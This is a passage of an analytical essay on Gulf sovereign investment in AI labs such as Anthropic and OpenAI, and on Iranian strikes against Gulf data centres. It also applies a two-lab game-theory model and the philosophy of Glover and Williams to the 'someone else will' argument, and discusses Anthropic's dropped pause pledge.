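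Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon ran American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. The same reasoning could make almost any American cloud company with military customers a target, whatever it did at the site.

In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the Amazon sites were still offline in mid-September. Amazon told customers to move elsewhere and said it couldn't restore data stored only in one of its UAE zones.

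Reports of the strikes don't list Stargate UAE among the damaged sites, and its builders kept working. But it is clearly in danger, since it is a larger and more famous American project in the same country. Days before Altman attended the Abu Dhabi energy conference in November, ExxonMobil and Chevron cancelled their executives' trips there because of security concerns, The Business Times reported.

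By then OpenAI's commitment was less firm than its announcements had suggested. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that, more than a year after the launch, nobody had signed a lease for OpenAI's part of the campus. G42 can keep building while the companies negotiate, so this doesn't contradict the progress OpenAI had reported. Without a lease, OpenAI could still ask for better protection or take less space, and would lose less if the site were attacked.

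The UAE is considering underground data centres, and the network of smaller sites that Reuters described would make any one attack less damaging. Security consultants estimate that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million a site, which is trivial for a $30 billion project, but these defences don't stop missiles.

Backups are a harder problem for governments. Amazon can move a customer's work to another country, but Emirati government bodies often want their data to stay in the UAE. One possible solution is a "digital embassy", a set of servers abroad that runs under the laws of the state that owns it. Estonia keeps copies of important databases in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter the site without Estonia's permission. No Gulf state has a digital embassy yet. An American lab could seek similar protection for its servers in Abu Dhabi, though it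 would still depend on the UAE to honor that protection in a crisis.

Taking investment from a Gulf shareholder does not expose an AI company's chips to attack. If Iran bombed every building that MGX owns in Abu Dhabi, the chips that Anthropic uses would not be damaged.

### Whether Gulf money stays separate from computing power

The usual objection to Amodei's distinction is that if MGX pays for research, Anthropic can spend another investor's money on data centres. This would matter if Anthropic were planning a site in the Gulf, because MGX could then indirectly help pay for it. But Anthropic's known sites are elsewhere, so Gulf investment has helped it buy computing power in places where Emirati police have no authority. The objection does show that Gulf money makes Anthropic stronger, which Amodei never denied.

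The money MGX earns is a more serious problem for Amodei. Its gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic equals two-thirds of the expected cost of Stargate UAE. When he wrote his memo in July 2025, Abu Dhabi already had plenty of money but lacked permission to buy chips. Export controls were keeping investors from turning profits into computing power.

Washington has since removed much of that barrier. G42 can buy chips without a licence until at least April 2027, and BIS intends to "favorably review" MGX's own applications to bring chips into the UAE. MGX, an Anthropic shareholder, may therefore come to own advanced chips in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi could pay for them without the profit from its Anthropic shares, so that profit probably makes little practical difference. But Amodei's argument relied on a restriction that Anthropic doesn't control, and Anthropic hasn't publicly explained whether the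 change affects its view of MGX.

Gulf companies also own computing sites in the United States. MGX is part of the group that bought Aligned Data Centers. Core42 raised $550 million from HSBC in June 2026 and is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. It has also leased 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. A lab that rented space from either company would have a Gulf landlord, but it could turn to American police and courts if the landlord shut off the power or interfered with its machines.

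Anthropic's promise about the region doesn't cover sites like these. Anthropic isn't known to rent from Aligned or Core42, but it does rent from SpaceX, which merged with xAI. MGX and QIA both invested in xAI, so they probably own a little of SpaceX and earn something from Anthropic's payments. A small stake in SpaceX would give them no more access to the chips than their shares in Anthropic do.

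These American investments are connected to chips in Abu Dhabi, because the UAE promised to invest in American AI infrastructure as part of the agreement that gave it access to the chips. Purchases such as Aligned may count toward that promise, though BIS hasn't said which investments do. If they count, a lab that rents from a Gulf-owned site in Texas or New York gives Abu Dhabi slightly more reason to make the investments Washington expects in return for chips. The lab's weights, however, would stay under American law.

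## Whether one company's refusal changes anything

Amodei wrote in the July 2025 memo that Anthropic had failed to keep the industry away from Gulf money and now had to cope with the result alone. The argument behind this remark is that if one lab turns a fund away, the fund will invest in a rival. The Gulf state then owns as much of the AI industry as it would have otherwise, the rival has more money, and the lab that refused has weakened itself for nothing. If that lab was the most careful, as Anthropic's founders believe theirs is, its refusal has made AI slightly more dangerous.

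The argument assumes that the fund has an equally good alternative, that the refusal won't change what other labs do, and that refusing brings the lab no reward.

### Two labs and one fund

Suppose a Gulf fund has $4 billion to invest in two AI labs. If both accept, each gets $2 billion. If only one accepts, it gets all $4 billion. If neither does, the fund buys something unrelated to AI.

Each lab gains one point for every billion dollars it is ahead of the other and loses one for every billion it is behind. Both labs also think the investment does harm whichever lab receives it, so each loses half a point for every billion the fund invests in either. The numbers are invented.

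| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A 0, B 0 | A −6, B 2 |
| A accepts | A 2, B −6 | A −2, B −2 |

If B refuses, A scores 2 by accepting and 0 by refusing. If B accepts, A scores −2 by accepting and −6 by refusing. Whatever B does, A scores higher by accepting, and the same is true of B. Both therefore accept and score −2, although each would have scored 0 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Jack Clark saw in OpenAI's "countries plan", but with labs in place of governments.

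A lab whose rival accepts would still do better by accepting, even if it cared more about the harm. If A counted 10 points of harm for each billion dollars invested, it would score −40 by accepting and −44 by refusing. The fund invests $4 billion either way, so A's refusal prevents no harm.

That changes if the fund has no equal alternative. Suppose B still gets only $2 billion when A refuses, and the other $2 billion leaves the industry. If A alone refuses, it now loses 2 points for falling behind and 1 point for the harm, for a score of −3. Accepting is still slightly better, at −2. If A put the harm above 1 point per billion, refusing would be better whatever B did.

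In between, some fraction *r* of the refused money goes to the rival. When the rival accepts, refusing is better if the harm per billion exceeds (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*) points. This threshold is 1 point if none of the refused money goes to the rival and 3 points if half of it does. If all of it does, refusing is never better.

If A's refusal might persuade B to refuse too, then under the original numbers A trades a certain −2 for a chance of 0 and a risk of −6. Refusing is worthwhile if B is more than two-thirds likely to follow. If the refused money would leave the industry, B only has to be more than one-third likely to follow.

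Staff and customers might also reward a refusal. The reward would have to be worth more than 4 points in the original example, but only 1 point if the refused money left the industry.

Suppose the money leaves the industry, the reward is worth half a point, and B has a one-in-five chance of following. None of these would justify refusing by itself, but together they give A an average score of −1.9 for refusing, slightly better than the −2 it gets by accepting.

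### Whether MGX would have taken its money to a rival

MGX already backed OpenAI and xAI when it co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round, even though, as EnterpriseAM noted, people often saw backing one lab as "taking sides" at the time. The futility argument fits a fund that wants one AI investment and will take the next best if it has to, but MGX has behaved more like a fund that wants stakes in several labs.

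Kuhn makes a similar point about jobs in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. Some firms have no fixed number of posts and hire every qualified person they can find, so an applicant who turns them down doesn't free a place for anyone else. If MGX invests this way, a refusal by Anthropic would have left it with its OpenAI and xAI shares and nothing in place of Anthropic's.

If Anthropic had refused MGX's investment, MGX would still have had money to spend. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush into AI, and MGX wants more than $100 billion under management. Most of the refused money would therefore probably have stayed in AI, though not necessarily in a rival lab. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists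 TikTok, Binance and the data-centre companies Khazna and Vantage among the 14 companies in MGX's first fund. MGX says it looks for "differentiated and restricted opportunities". Few companies resemble Anthropic, so MGX could not easily have found a similar investment.

Even if the money Anthropic refused had gone to OpenAI, OpenAI might not have ended up with more capital. If MGX had taken more of the last portion of OpenAI's March 2026 round, another firm would have had to take less and could have put the difference into Anthropic. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, describes a similar chain in the job market, where each person who fills a vacancy leaves another behind. Among investors, the chain could end with both labs holding the same capital as before but with different shareholders. In that case, Anthropic would have lost little by refusing, and Abu Dhabi would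 have owned more of OpenAI and none of Anthropic.

The futility argument is stronger for the autumn of 2026. OpenAI was struggling to fill its round, so extra money from MGX would not have displaced other investors. But by then Anthropic was about to list, and MGX could soon have bought its shares on the stock market without its consent.

xAI did not have to wait for anyone to turn MGX away either. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN put $3 billion into its $20 billion round in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reports, and Qatar's QIA, the Oman Investment Authority and the Saudi firm Kingdom Holding had invested in December 2024. Refusal by Anthropic would not have cut off this money.

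All this suggests that only a minority of the money Anthropic might have refused would have strengthened its rivals. If the fraction was a quarter, the threshold in the example is about 1.7 points. Anthropic's decision would then have depended on how bad it thought the investment was, which is irrelevant under the futility argument. This doesn't prove that Anthropic should have refused.

### Whether other labs would have noticed

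Anthropic's early reluctance to take Gulf money is a partial test of whether refusal influences rivals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (September 2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored". During that period, MGX joined OpenAI's October 2024 round and invested again at a $300 billion valuation, according to Quartz (2026). Neither OpenAI nor xAI seems to have hesitated because of Anthropic's reluctance.

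But the public learned of Anthropic's refusal of Saudi money from unnamed sources, and the company did not announce a principle that journalists could have used to judge its rivals. A private refusal can't do much to change what other people think acceptable.

The public dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 had more effect. Anthropic's refusal did not stop OpenAI from signing its own agreement with the department. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later conceded its deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and renegotiated it to add restrictions on how intelligence agencies could use its models. Some doubted that the contract would protect Americans much, because the government has often claimed that practices such as buying commercial data about them in bulk are legal. Still, the contrast with Anthropic probably contributed to OpenAI getting stricter terms than it had first accepted.

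In The Intercept's opinion, the dispute also helped Anthropic by giving it "a killer marketing advantage". Refusing Emirati money would have been harder to market, because most customers care more about whether an AI system might spy on them than about who owns 1% of its maker. Employees may care more about ownership than customers do, since staff objections reportedly ended the countries plan at OpenAI. But nobody has shown that Anthropic lost recruits over MGX.

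### Glover and Williams on "if I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers have argued about this excuse for half a century. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, described a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work but correctly points out that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover wrote that if this is a good excuse, it is also available to hired killers and to the overseer of a gas chamber at Belsen.

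Most people dismiss the excuse in those cases. But anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as Glover did, will find it hard to refute. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, he held that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference.

Glover also rejected the usual reply, "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be alarming if every lab took money from autocrats, but asking what would happen if every lab took it only when a rival would otherwise get it raises the futility argument again.

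Glover replied that people who use the excuse usually overlook side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can do more useful research and can campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite, while one who takes it for some subtle reason will persuade few people if he campaigns. Glover also described "spirals", in which each person's choice makes the same choice easier for the next, as in a run on a currency. He admitted that these effects depend on who refuses. A refusal by an obscure chemist might not matter at all, but one by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, and Anthropic's position is much closer to Russell's.

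The excuse that one's part is too small to matter fails for a different reason. Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argued that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Similarly, a lab can't excuse itself by saying that its shares are a small part of a large Emirati portfolio. But this principle doesn't answer the point about rivals, because if another company would have supplied the same profit, the total harm stays the same.

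Bernard Williams, writing two years before Glover, thought such calculations left out something important about the person making the choice. The University of Notre Dame's teaching page *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells his best-known case. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a chemical-weapons laboratory and points out that the job will still exist if George refuses it. In Williams's version, the man who would take the job instead would pursue the research more zealously. Anyone who counts only consequences should tell George to accept.

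Williams objected that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, not for what others do. If George refuses and his replacement builds worse weapons, the weapons are the replacement's work. Williams argued that it attacks George's integrity to demand that he drop a conviction he has built his life around merely because other people's plans have changed the calculation. By integrity he meant the unity of a person's convictions and actions. He did not think that integrity must always outweigh the calculation. In another of his cases, a traveller can save 19 prisoners by shooting one, and Williams thought the calculation probably gave the right answer.

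George's situation is a lot like Anthropic's account of its own, including the less scrupulous replacement who would step in after a refusal. But Williams was defending deeply held commitments, and Anthropic probably had none against Gulf money. It had let Mubadala become a shareholder in 2024, and Amodei dismissed the principle that bad people should never benefit in his memo. The founders' commitment to safe AI is better documented, and Amodei thought taking the money served it.

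Glover replied to Williams that when people keep their hands clean, others often suffer for it. He was suspicious of anyone too attached to their own virtue, and retold Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman whom an angel pulls from a lake of fire by an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners cling to her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover thought that admiring people who refuse to take part in a wrong doesn't commit us to thinking they chose correctly.

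Refusing Gulf money would have harmed others only if Anthropic had then fallen behind and a less careful lab had taken its place. Gulf funds probably supplied at most a tenth of the company's capital, so that harm looks small, and Glover's own method gives a fairly good case for refusing.

Later writers used the excuse to give career advice. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) gave it as one reason why a morally controversial but lucrative career can be defensible for someone who gives the earnings to charity. Todd, who helped found the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had also promoted the idea, but backed away from it in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). He wrote that when someone turns down a skilled job, it often stays unfilled because there is no suitable substitute. MGX would have had the same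 difficulty finding a substitute for Anthropic.

### Arguing for a rule without following it

A lab can sincerely believe that no lab should take Gulf money and still take it while the others do. People who favour higher taxes rarely send the government extra money, and few of us think them insincere, because one person's cheque would achieve almost nothing and the tax would achieve a lot. This defence works when a rule is justified by the effects of everyone following it, but not when the act is wrong in itself. A slaveholder who supported abolition, for example, should have freed his slaves without waiting for it to become law.

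Amodei complained of a "race to the bottom" among the labs, which only a common rule could fix. He was also reluctant to enrich dictators, and that concern applies to Anthropic whatever its rivals do, so the lack of a common rule is a weaker excuse for accepting Gulf money despite it.

A company's support for a rule is more convincing when it spends money or political capital on getting the rule adopted, since anyone can claim to favour a rule that nobody is about to adopt. Anthropic has done this for transparency rules. Amodei wrote that the company wanted a national AI standard but couldn't wait for Congress, so it had supported SB 53, a Californian bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic had already published its own.

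Anthropic isn't known to have publicly proposed any limit on Gulf investment in frontier labs, and the quoted passages of the memo don't describe how it had tried to prevent the practice. To be sincere about wanting a rule, it would have to name one, such as a cap on the shares that a frontier lab may sell to funds controlled by unelected governments. It would probably have to take the idea to Congress, because an agreement among rivals to shut out an investor could break US antitrust law. It would also have to say openly that it was taking the money in the meantime, and take no more than it needed to keep up. That last condition is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision to let MGX buy more shares in the listing when it already had ample reserves.

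A rule requiring labs to disclose their Gulf shareholders' stakes would be even easier, because Anthropic could follow it before other labs did and lose very little.

### The pause pledge and the call for a slowdown

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. When Anthropic removed the pledge, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As with Gulf money, the reasoning is that a lab that stops alone leaves the most advanced research to others who may be less careful.

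In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators inside the labs, industry-wide coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, the company won't attempt the rest alone and still plans to speed up its research with AI. On that reading, Anthropic plans to accelerate until the industry agrees on a limit.

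Anthropic has a better argument against a long pause than it had for taking Gulf money. Turning away one fund would have cost it a modest amount of capital that it could probably have replaced. During a long pause, it could lose its customers and its place at the frontier, and with them most of its influence over other labs.

Critics doubt that such conditions will ever lead to restraint. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a complaint that Anthropic never set out how it would decide to halt, and that fundraising and competition drive its decisions more than its formal safety procedures do. A condition about having a lead adds to the problem, because Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant. If every lab adopted the same condition, only the leader could have to pause, and in a close race no lab would.

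An unconditional pledge is not much better than a conditional one if a company drops it when it becomes expensive. Anthropic can fairly say that a weaker promise it intends to keep is more honest than a strong one it would have broken, but its staff, customers and investors had heard the strong one for years.

The two-lab example shows that conditional promises can sometimes work. Suppose both labs put the harm at 1.5 points per billion, and all refused money goes to the rival. A lab scores 0 if both refuse, −2 if only it accepts, −6 if both accept and −10 if only it refuses. Each would refuse if it were sure the other would too, so a promise to refuse "if you do" is enough, provided each can check on the other. If they put the harm at the original half a point per billion, each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, and only a penalty would make them keep it.

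OpenAI's response to the September essay suggests that going first can help. Altman said he agreed with Amodei and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. That step is easier than slowing down, and so far it is only a pledge, but a rival did follow a commitment that Anthropic had made alone.

A shared rule on Gulf money would also be easier to check than a shared limit on the pace of research. Labs usually announce their main investors, and the US government can already review some foreign stakes, but research pace is hard to measure from outside. Yet Anthropic has publicly proposed coordination on the pace of research and is not known to have proposed a similar effort on Gulf money.
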